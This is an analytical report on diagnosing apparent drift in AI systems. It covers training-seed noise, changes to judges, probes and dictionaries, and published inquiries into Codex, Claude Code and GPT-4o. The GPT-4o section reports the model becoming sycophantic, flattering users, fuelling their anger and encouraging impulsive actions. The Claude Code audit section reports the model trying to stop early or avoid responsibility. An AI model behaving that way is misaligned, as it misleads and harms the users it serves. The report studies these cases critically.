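The five runs have a mean of 0.200 and a standard deviation of 0.0064. The difference between this mean and a new run on the same data has a standard error of 0.0064 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.0071, so June's model is 0.020/0.0071 = 2.8 standard errors from the mean. The 5% threshold is also about 2.8, using Student's t-distribution to allow for the small sample, so the evidence that the new data changed the reading is borderline.

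The engineers could easily have been much more confident, because both sets of weights processed the same requests and the comparison between them had a standard error of only 0.001. The difference of 0.020 is 20 times as large, which is overwhelming evidence that June's weights score higher, but it doesn't show whether the new data or an unlucky seed caused the difference. Several fine-tunes on the new data would help distinguish the two. With four runs on each dataset and the same spread between runs, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of 0.0064 × √(2/4) = 0.0045.

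Few developers can afford to repeat the original training of a large model even once. They could estimate the variation between training runs on a smaller model, but this may overstate the variation in a large model's token probabilities, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models ended up more alike. Nobody has shown how the variation in probe scores and other activation statistics changes with model size.

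## When has the measuring method changed and not the model?

In the crossed replay, 0.015 of the support assistant's 0.090 rise came from a new probe. Changes to other parts of the measuring method can also look like drift.

| Part of the instrument | How a change can look like drift |
|---|---|
| Test items | Harder questions replace easy ones, or a task relies on a web page that has since changed |
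| Prompt template | New wording leads the model to answer in a different form |
| Answer parser | The parser accepts "yes" but counts "Yes" as wrong |
| AI judge | A new version of the judge gives the same answers higher marks |
| Reasoning setting | The model has less room to reason before it answers |
| Time and memory limits | Slow downloads use up the time allowed for a task |
| Probe | Refitting changes the direction, scale or offset of the score |
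| Feature dictionary | Retraining divides the activations into different features |

Some of these effects are large. Switching off reasoning lowered the score of Kaplan's model by about 30 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested five prompt wordings on a multiple-choice test. Four of them gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

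A measuring method can also fail without changing if the model starts to answer in a way the method can't handle. This problem was part of the best-known dispute about drift in a commercial model.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. The first version of the paper attracted wide attention for a test with 500 prime numbers. GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of them as prime in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without edits also fell, from 52% to 10%.

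In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to both tests. Since every number in the first test was prime, a model that always answered "prime" would score 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". In the programming test, the June version added text around its code, such as the quotation marks that format code in a chat window. The test counted this as failure even when the code was correct.

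Chen and colleagues then revised the paper. They added 500 composite numbers and tested the programs again with the extra text removed.

| GPT-4 test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The same, without being told to reason step by step | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Programs that pass as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that pass once the extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |

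The programming result reversed, but the March version still did much better on the balanced number test. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that both versions were guessing, probably because the two groups used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, its overall score implies that it got about 70% of these easier composites right. It could probably find small factors, and guessed "prime" when it found none.

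The finding that GPT-4's behaviour had changed still holds. Even when told to reason step by step, the June version usually gave only an answer, and its average reply on the number test shrank from 638 characters to four. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change. They distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do, from its *behaviour*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A second mathematical task in the revised paper supports their distinction. Between the two versions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when it was told to reason, but rose from 27% to 32% when it wasn't, so most of the loss seems to come from the missing reasoning. The results don't support the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

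### Agent benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI agents have more parts that can break, because each task comes with its own software environment. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. Its developers reviewed the tasks extensively before release, yet *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found defects in 28 of them. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since its release. In the other 16, the grading code didn't match the instructions. One task's grading code rejected any solution that altered a database file by even one byte, although the instructions didn't forbid changing the file.

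The researchers ran 19 agents on both the old version and a repaired one, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958), but individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points. Some of this is noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores from single runs of the same agent on another benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The repairs also affected agents unequally. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored over 7 points above the general trend, while the two weakest agents did worse than before. A team that switched versions between evaluations therefore could not correct for the switch by subtracting a fixed number of points.

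Time limits can make a slow agent look incapable. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, than with the Terminus-2 harness. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit 32-fold, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that lifting the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised success rates by 5 to 10 points. It also reports that tasks can lose time when the server running the model responds slowly, or when several tasks share one network connection and download their software more slowly. So even if the weights, tasks and limits stayed the same, a busy server could make more tasks run out of time, and the lower monthly score would look like a loss of ability.

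Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. When the first number in the benchmark's version changes, users must run the agents again. When the second changes, they must regrade the results, and when only the third changes, they can reuse the old scores.

### A new AI judge

Replacing an AI judge can change the scores of identical answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a newer judge isn't reliably better. Of the upgrades they tested between neighbouring versions or sizes, only the one from a very small Qwen model to a larger one gave a robust improvement.

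Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for a text x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) contains the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w gives their weights, b is an offset and g converts the result into a mark. If only b changes, all the texts move in the same direction and keep their order, so a conversion formula can correct the scores. If w changes, some texts change places, and the new judge has to rescore them. If g becomes nearly flat, almost every text gets the same mark and no correction can recover the differences.

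They tested three upgrades on a fixed collection of machine-learning research proposals.

| Judge upgrade | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 (compatible with zero) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 59% |

Upgrading the judge changed the selection by 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same judge did. The most serious problems don't show up in the averages. Gemma 4 marked the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and the strongest third 0.43 higher, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same mark, despite writing specific comments on each. It could still tell good computer code from bad, so a team needs to test a new judge on the kind of material it will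 grade.

A provider can also change a judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to detect this with *anchors*, a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. The current judge regularly rescores some of them. A change in the product can't affect these old answers, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge. The method runs one betting test on the anchors and another on the product's scores. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the product test does.

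The method needs enough anchors. Li simulated a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge of chatbot answers. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new answers, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20, it did so in only four. In another test, an artificial change made the judge much harsher, and the smaller anchor set registered this so slowly that the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. If the judge and the product both change, the method reports only the judge change, even with enough anchors. Engineers would then have to restore the old judge or recalibrate the new one before measuring the product's drift.

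### Error bars that leave out the instrument

The usual standard error covers only the choice of test items. Messing adds the choice of prompt and judge. Leaving out interactions between them, the variance of an average score is roughly

σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M,

for N items, V prompt wordings and M judges. Adding more items reduces only the first term. In Messing's analyses of safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large. On the safety benchmark, differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance.

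Collecting more data can make a misleading result look more certain. In a simulation with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, treating different harnesses as different prompts. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but the corrected intervals overlapped for all 16.

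These larger errors apply only partly when a team uses the same judge and prompt in January and June, because any constant bias cancels when the team subtracts one reading from the other. The bias no longer cancels if the team changes the judge. For example, if average scores vary between judges with a standard deviation of 3 points, replacing one judge with another would typically shift the reading by about 3 × √2 = 4.2 points, however many answers the team grades.

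### Old probes and dictionaries on new weights

New weights can make an old probe useless, as with the probes that fell to near chance after 1,500 more training steps. Refitting the probe may restore its accuracy, but it can also change the scale of the score. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number keeps every score on the same side of zero, so the probe classifies each request as before, but the average score is multiplied by that number too. If June's probe were January's with w and b multiplied by 1.055, that alone would raise the support assistant's score from 0.275 to 0.290.

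The engineers could put both probes on a common scale by scoring January's stored activations with each probe, then expressing June's scores as standard deviations from January's mean. This works only if the new probe classifies the old activations correctly. Using the new model's activations as the baseline would avoid that problem, but it would remove any real shift that the new weights caused.

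Sparse autoencoders raise similar problems. The *encoder* turns an activation vector x into feature strengths z and sets weak ones to zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and together the columns form the feature dictionary.

Chopra argues that if a frozen autoencoder's features change after fine-tuning, the change must come from the model. This is correct if the inputs and pipeline are identical, because a fixed function can give a different result only if the activations differ. But the features may no longer mean the same thing. The autoencoder's threshold can also exaggerate small changes. A feature with strength 1.02 and a threshold of 1.00 disappears if its strength falls to 0.99. This may be one reason Chopra's features changed so much more than the activations did.

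The main objection is that the dictionary may no longer describe the activations well. Chopra acknowledges earlier evidence that reconstruction can get worse after fine-tuning. If the reconstruction x̂ captures less of the activation x, feature counts can stay steady while the model changes in ways the dictionary doesn't cover.

New inputs can also make a dictionary capture less of a model's activations, even when the model is unchanged. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare the main directions in which activations vary with those that the dictionary covers. They call the distance between the two sets the *faithfulness gap*, and prove that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of its square. In the simplest case, where a single direction turns by an angle θ, the dictionary misses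 a share sin²θ of the activation's squared length, which is 3% at 10 degrees and 25% at 30 degrees.

Lim and colleagues' remedy rotates the decoder's directions towards the new activations, then adjusts them to improve the reconstruction. It needs no labels, and in their experiments it matched or beat full retraining at identifying features that affect the model's output. Since the encoder stays the same, each input activates the same features as before. A monitor that counts active features would therefore give exactly the same reading, so engineers could still compare readings from before and after the update. But Lim and colleagues warn that a feature's meaning may still change, so engineers would have to check its label again.

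Another option is to train a new dictionary for each version of the model, then match the features across versions. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) did this at seven points during the training of two small Pythia models. They accepted a match between two features if the correlation between their strengths over 20,000 text positions was at least 0.5.

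The study found about 50 long-lasting features in each model. What activated these features was largely settled after the first 1% of training, but their directions kept changing long afterwards. In the smaller model, putting the early directions back into the final dictionary harmed predictions about as much as removing the features. Features are therefore easier to follow by what activates them than by their direction.

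Matching features by correlation doesn't put them in common units, because the correlation stays the same if one dictionary doubles the strength of every feature. Two features with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. Before counting unmatched features as drift, engineers should train two dictionaries on the same version of the model and check how many features fail to match by chance.

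### Checking the instrument

The most direct check is to score the same stored material with both the old and new instruments. For a new judge, engineers would grade old answers again, and for a new probe, they would rescore old activations. If the old instrument will soon be unavailable, they should first run both versions for several evaluations. They should compare individual items as well as averages, since an average would have hidden most of the difference between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

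For a sparse autoencoder, they should also track the share of variation that it fails to reconstruct,

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. If this share rises when January's weights process June's requests, the new requests are a poor fit for the dictionary. If it rises when June's weights process January's requests, the new weights are. In either case, a change in feature counts becomes harder to interpret.

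A *reference model* helps when several parts of the instrument may have changed. The engineers keep a copy of January's model with its original pipeline and measure it at every evaluation, with the same fixed probe set and instrument they use for the live system. If June's probe is January's multiplied by 1.055, the reference model's reading will be 1.055 times its January value, even though that model hasn't changed.

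| Fixed probe set | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.011 |
| Live system | 0.200 | 0.237 | 0.037 |

The reference model hasn't changed, so its rise of 0.011 comes from the change of probe. Subtracting that rise from the live system's change leaves 0.026. The old probe would have given 0.025, slightly less because the new probe also magnifies the real change.

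Agent benchmarks can use a stored correct solution in a similar way. Buchanan and colleagues reran the solution to each task because the cheaper AI auditors they tried often disagreed about which tasks outside changes had affected. A correct solution that no longer passes points to a fault in the task or its environment.

A steady reference reading doesn't prove that the instrument works on the new model, because a probe that still reads January's activations perfectly may misread June's. Li's anchors have the same weakness, since a judge can be consistent on old answers and still misjudge a new style of writing. The engineers therefore also need fresh examples from the live system. They can run prompts known to be harmful or harmless through the new weights and check that the probe still separates them. To check a parser, they can read a sample of the answers it marked wrong. In 2023, this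 check would have revealed the extra quotation marks around GPT-4's code.

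## What did investigations of declining AI products find?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both investigated complaints that a product was getting worse, and published what their engineers found. The investigations looked at product quality, not probe scores or other internal statistics, so they are relevant to internal drift only because they show how several causes can combine into one apparent decline. Unlike the researchers in most controlled studies, the engineers did not know in advance what was causing the problem.

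### OpenAI's Codex inquiry

Public complaints about the coding agent Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex. According to Tibo, the team saw no immediate sign of a decline in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics. In late October, the team nevertheless assigned a group of engineers to spend a week proposing causes and testing them one by one.

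The team first simplified the system. All OpenAI employees switched to the set-up that customers use, and engineers removed over 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn a piece of code on for some requests and off for others. Sixty flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, far too many to test. Engineers also changed the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the exact conversation and the machine that processed it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

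| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some machines give worse answers | Evaluations on each type of hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines |
| A new version of the client (the program on the user's computer) | Evaluations of all versions from 0.40 on | No decline reported; version 0.45 did equally well with about 10% fewer tokens |
| Software between the client and the model alters requests | Comparison of raw tokens across versions spanning months, and a review of over 100 code changes | Two extra newline characters, which the team judged harmless |
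| New prompts | Evaluations of two months of prompt changes | No contribution found |
| Web search | Evaluations with search switched on | No contribution found |
| Slower service | Analysis of response times | Response times had improved overall |

To investigate the hardware question, the team also trained models to predict how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on hardware, client version, time of day and other factors. The results gave some support to the suspicion about older machines, but they would be weak evidence on their own because people stop using a product for many reasons. Running the same evaluation on each machine type is a much better test.

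The token comparison is the most direct test in the table. If two versions of the software turn a request into the same tokens, the way they prepare that request can't have caused a difference in the answer. The newlines were a real change to the pipeline, however, and OpenAI published no figures from the analysis that ruled them out as a cause.

The clearest gradual change was in *compaction*. When a conversation nearly fills the amount of text the model can process, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each additional compaction in a session. Greater use of compaction could also shift an internal statistic without any change to the weights. If the support assistant's conversations had a mean probe score of 0.20 without compaction and 0.25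 with it, a rise in the share of compacted conversations from 10% to 50% would raise the overall mean from 0.205 to 0.225. The cause would be partly D, because users brought more material, and partly P, because the software summarised it.

The remaining findings were smaller. Users were connecting more external tools. When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted and recreated it, which could cause trouble if interrupted halfway. The sampling bug that made Codex switch languages affected under 0.25% of sessions, too few to explain a general decline.

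Tibo concluded that the cause was a combination of changes in use and smaller faults, rather than a single large problem. The report doesn't estimate how much each one contributed. It also doesn't establish how large the overall decline was, or whether there was one.

### A bug that the Codex inquiry missed

In January 2026 a Codex user found another fault, which Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced to a security routine that ran before the main program started. The routine deleted certain *environment variables*, settings that tell programs where to find shared software libraries. When Codex ran a user's code, the code could fail to find its fast mathematics or graphics-chip libraries and switch to slow substitutes without an error message. In Fitch's benchmark, a calculation that should have taken 0.239 seconds took 2.71, about 11 times as long.

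OpenAI's records confirm most of this. OpenAI restored the variables in version 0.80.0, and the release notes describe slowdowns of more than tenfold and credit Fitch's investigation. In *fix*, the message attached to OpenAI's code change, a developer explains that the team had added the routine as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. According to a comment in the deleted code, it did not run in debug builds, the versions that developers use to look for faults. An engineer who tried to reproduce the slowdown in a debug build would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

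The first faulty version, 0.43, came out on 1 October 2025, so the inquiry's evaluations of client versions included it. They probably missed the fault because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted variables. OpenAI's result was correct for those machines, but it could not show that the new versions worked properly for all users.

Fitch goes further on another page, writing that OpenAI's specialists searched for weeks and missed the root cause. The bug was real, but it can't have caused the original complaints, which began about two weeks before the first faulty version. It also affected only people with particular set-ups, and neither side has published how many there were.

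The bug may still explain one of the inquiry's observations. Tibo reports that in a few sessions the model kept retrying tasks with longer time limits, and attributes this to the model's persistence. But a program running 11 times too slowly would also justify longer time limits, and Fitch lists timeouts among the bug's effects. Someone would have to check those sessions for missing variables to find out whether the bug was involved.

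### Anthropic's Claude Code inquiry

Anthropic began investigating complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, in early March 2026 and published its findings in late April. It traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
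| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those idle for over an hour |
| Prompt line asking for short replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new prompt |

A user could have encountered both of the first two faults in late March, neither of them on 12 April, and the third on 17 April. Averaging over all users would hide these dates, much as a staged rollout can make one abrupt change look gradual.

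Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users disagreed about whether the extra speed justified the loss in capability, but most never changed the setting, even after Anthropic made it more visible.

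The second change was meant to save computing. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers cache recent requests to make the next one cheaper, but clear them after a period of inactivity. A session that had been idle for an hour would have to resume without the cache anyway, so engineers decided to delete its old reasoning once, when it resumed. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. The model lost the record of why it had made earlier edits, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

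The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers could reproduce it only in a session that had been idle for an hour, so replaying stored requests would have missed it unless the replay included the pauses. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, including some in which engineers were testing the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. When given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

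The third change was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the inquiry, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

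This is a controlled comparison, but Anthropic gives no error bar. Single runs of the same agent can differ by 3%, and an engineer who checks many prompt lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. Both models showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also writes that the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so its effect alone may differ from 3%.

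Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither staff use nor existing evaluations reproduced the problems. Many employees were also using a version of the program that differed from the public one.

### An outside audit of Claude Code

Some users collected their own evidence before Anthropic published its findings. In the best-known case, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 session files on GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. The audit was possible because Claude Code stores a record of each session on the user's computer. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a text of the audit, explains that Claude wrote it from one user's logs from 30 January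 to 1 April 2026.

The main behavioural finding is that Claude began reading much less of the surrounding code before editing files. The last column below follows from the audit's counts of edits that Claude made without first reading the file, but is not in the audit itself.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits without a recent read of the file | Edits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | about 80 |
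| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | about 620 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | about 930 |

The audit attributes the decline to shorter reasoning. Each block of reasoning in the logs has a *signature*, a coded string whose length correlates with the length of the reasoning (correlation 0.971). The audit uses the signatures to estimate that the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March.

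InfoQ judges that the reported symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit poorly. More than 80% of the fall in files read per edit had happened by the second period, and the audit's weekly figures show that most of this fall occurred in mid-February, before any of the three changes. The reasoning bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the prompt line came two weeks after they ended. The lower default effort may not have applied either. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, reports Laurenzo's reply that the team had already been using maximum effort for some time. Estimated reasoning length after the default changed (600 characters) was also about the same as just before.

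A better candidate is a change on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 began setting the length of its own reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team pointed to this change on the forum Hacker News, posting as bcherny. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that Cherny later conceded that this mode sometimes allotted no reasoning at all. Anthropic's account of the three causes does not mention the mode.

Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in February, so the audit's baseline, which starts on 30 January, probably mixes two models. In the same weeks, the user gave Claude far more work. Edits per day rose nearly eightfold between the first two periods, and the audit says the user deliberately went from running one to three sessions at once to running more than five, spread over ten projects. Different projects may need different amounts of reading. The inputs, weights and pipeline may all have changed within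 a month, and the audit does not separate their effects.

The audit's main explanation is its weakest part. It links the loss of quality to a change in early March, when Anthropic gradually stopped showing the model's reasoning in the logs. Cherny replied that this changed only the display of the reasoning. The audit's figures are compatible with his reply, because the estimated amount of reasoning had already fallen by two thirds before the first block was hidden.

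One of its measures is how often a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, which was 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero seems to mean mainly that the behaviour wasn't being counted yet.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic declined to answer specific questions on the record from Fortune (2026), and denied the connection in a statement reported by Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The audit cannot settle the question either. Its estimates after 8 March vary considerably by time of day, and the audit presents this as a sign of rationing. But reasoning was shorter in the evening and at night than in working hours, and the estimate for the most extreme hour is based on 13 blocks.

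The audit therefore gives good evidence that Claude behaved differently for this user in March than in early February. Anthropic could test the most likely explanation by running the same coding tasks on Opus 4.6 with and without the new reasoning mode.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In the third case the model itself had changed. OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had realized that the model had become *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model.

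The decline was sudden, so the engineers knew to look at the update, but it was harder to explain why the update had this effect. It combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal in training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

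That explanation is plausible, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, but OpenAI published no experiment testing it. Restoring the old model removes all the changes at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes.

The two repairs also overlapped, so an improvement on Monday could have come from either. OpenAI could have separated their effects by running the updated model on the same conversations with each prompt, but neither account reports such a test.

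OpenAI had some warning before the release, because a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Users might have liked it because it flattered them, so the comparison couldn't show whether the model deserved their approval. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called the decision wrong.

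### How strong the evidence is

| Finding | Published support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted variables slowed some Codex users' programs | Code, dates, timings and a public fix | Outsiders can check it |
| Older machines made Codex slightly worse | Evaluations by type of hardware | Controlled test, but no figures |
| Compaction contributed to complaints about Codex | Rising use, and evaluations showing harm | Real effect of unknown size |
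| A prompt line made Claude Code worse | Tests with and without the line | Controlled test, but no error bar |
| Deleted reasoning made Claude Code forgetful | A bug that fits the symptoms, and its repair | Convincing mechanism; effect on quality not measured |
| The user-feedback signal made GPT-4o sycophantic | OpenAI's early assessment | Suggestion |

Most of the causes were ruled out on the companies' word. OpenAI does not give scores for the tests it used to rule out Codex's prompt and web search, or say how small a decline those tests could have detected. Anthropic says it quickly confirmed that its API and the software that runs the model were unaffected, but does not say how. InfoQ adds that the weights were also unaffected, but gives no separate evidence. *The Claude Code Nerf* mentions an outside benchmark of Claude Code that still showed normal performance in early April. This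 is only limited support, because Anthropic's own evaluations had also missed two faults that were active at the time.

Outsiders also have to take the repairs partly on trust. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found the instructions for short replies in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and thought the results improved. InfoQ treats this as confirmation that the prompt had been harmful. But the script also made the model reread files and check its work, which could have improved the results regardless of what the prompt contained.

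## What must be recorded so that drift can be traced?

How far engineers can trace drift depends largely on what they saved before anyone noticed it. The audit of Claude Code could not separate the possible causes, partly because the user had session files showing what the agent had done but could not use them to run February's system on March's tasks.

### A manifest for one reading

A reading depends on the inputs (D), the weights (W), the pipeline (P) and the instrument (E), so its record has to identify all four. A *manifest* lists everything that went into one reading. The table shows a manifest, with invented entries, for the support assistant's June reading of 0.290.

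| Source | Field | June's entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Sample | Hash of 2,000 requests, drawn at random from all of June | Did users change, or only the way the team picks requests? |
| D | Raw messages | Hash of the same requests before preprocessing | Did customers write them this way? |
| W | Weights | Hashes of the main file and the adapter, in the number format the server uses | Did the model change? |
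| W | Training | Base model, hash of the training data, random seed | Can the developer repeat the fine-tune to test for an unlucky seed? |
| P | Data processing | Code version, result of each join, age of each table | Which step altered the data? |
| P | Prompt | Hash of the system prompt and chat template, with any inserted date | Did the model receive new instructions? |
| P | Tokenizer | Hash | Did the same text become different tokens? |
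| P | Retrieval | Copy of the search index from 28 May | Did the model read different documents? |
| P | Routing | Model version for every request | Is the gradual rise really a staged rollout? |
| P | Settings | Feature flags, temperature, reasoning effort | Did a product decision change the reading? |
| P | Software | Hash of the container image, driver version, kernels | Did an update change the arithmetic? |
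| P | Hardware | Chip type, GPUs per copy of the model, number format, batch sizes | Did new machines shift the reading? |
| E | Probe | Hash of w and b, layer 16, last eight tokens | Did the team change the probe? |
| E | Test | Hashes of the fixed probe set and the evaluation code | Did the team change the test? |
| – | Result | 0.290, standard error 0.010, score of every request | Is the rise larger than noise, and which requests caused it? |

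Some of these fields are easy to forget because no engineer edits them. A stale table changes the model's inputs even when the code stays the same. The causal maps of Leest and colleagues include data freshness as a possible cause, alongside the model version.

Reproducing the arithmetic alone requires a shorter list of records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced activations to the last bit on ordinary serving software by fixing five things: the chip type, the weights as deployed, the way the model is split across GPUs, the versions of all software and kernels, and the batch size at each step. The exceptions were a few routines for integer-quantized weights, where the result depends on which GPU cores finish first. Exact version numbers matter because some updates change the results. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA,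 Nvidia's GPU software, changed activations by 1 to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100 chip.

*Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) is a good example of how to keep such records. It lists the exact versions of 129 software packages and, because the original data source had no revision number, gives a hash of the data.

The best test of a manifest is to rebuild the system from it and repeat the reading while the original is still running. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) shows why this is necessary. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. They recorded the hash of the weights, the software image and the chip type, but could not obtain the driver version. They then asked the model repeatedly to rank the same sets of ten candidates. On a quiet server, 98.7%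 of well-formed repeat rankings were identical, compared with 89.3% when eight other streams of requests were running. The manifest looked nearly complete, but the details in it did not fully determine the system's behaviour under load.

### Logs and runnable copies

A log can show that something changed, but engineers need an archive to run the old version again. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's configuration codes, which can reveal a change but can't be used to restore an earlier configuration. If the support assistant's company had logged only the hash of January's weights, its engineers would have known in June that the weights had changed, but they could not have found that the new weights added 0.020 on January's requests and 0.040 on June's.

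Archived results let engineers redo an analysis, but they can't replace rerunning the model. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* is based on 320 stored responses from two OpenAI snapshots. Anyone can repeat the analysis of those responses exactly, but sending the same requests again would produce different ones, and OpenAI may withdraw the snapshots. Similarly, engineers can score stored activations with a new probe, but they can't use them to test other weights or another prompt.

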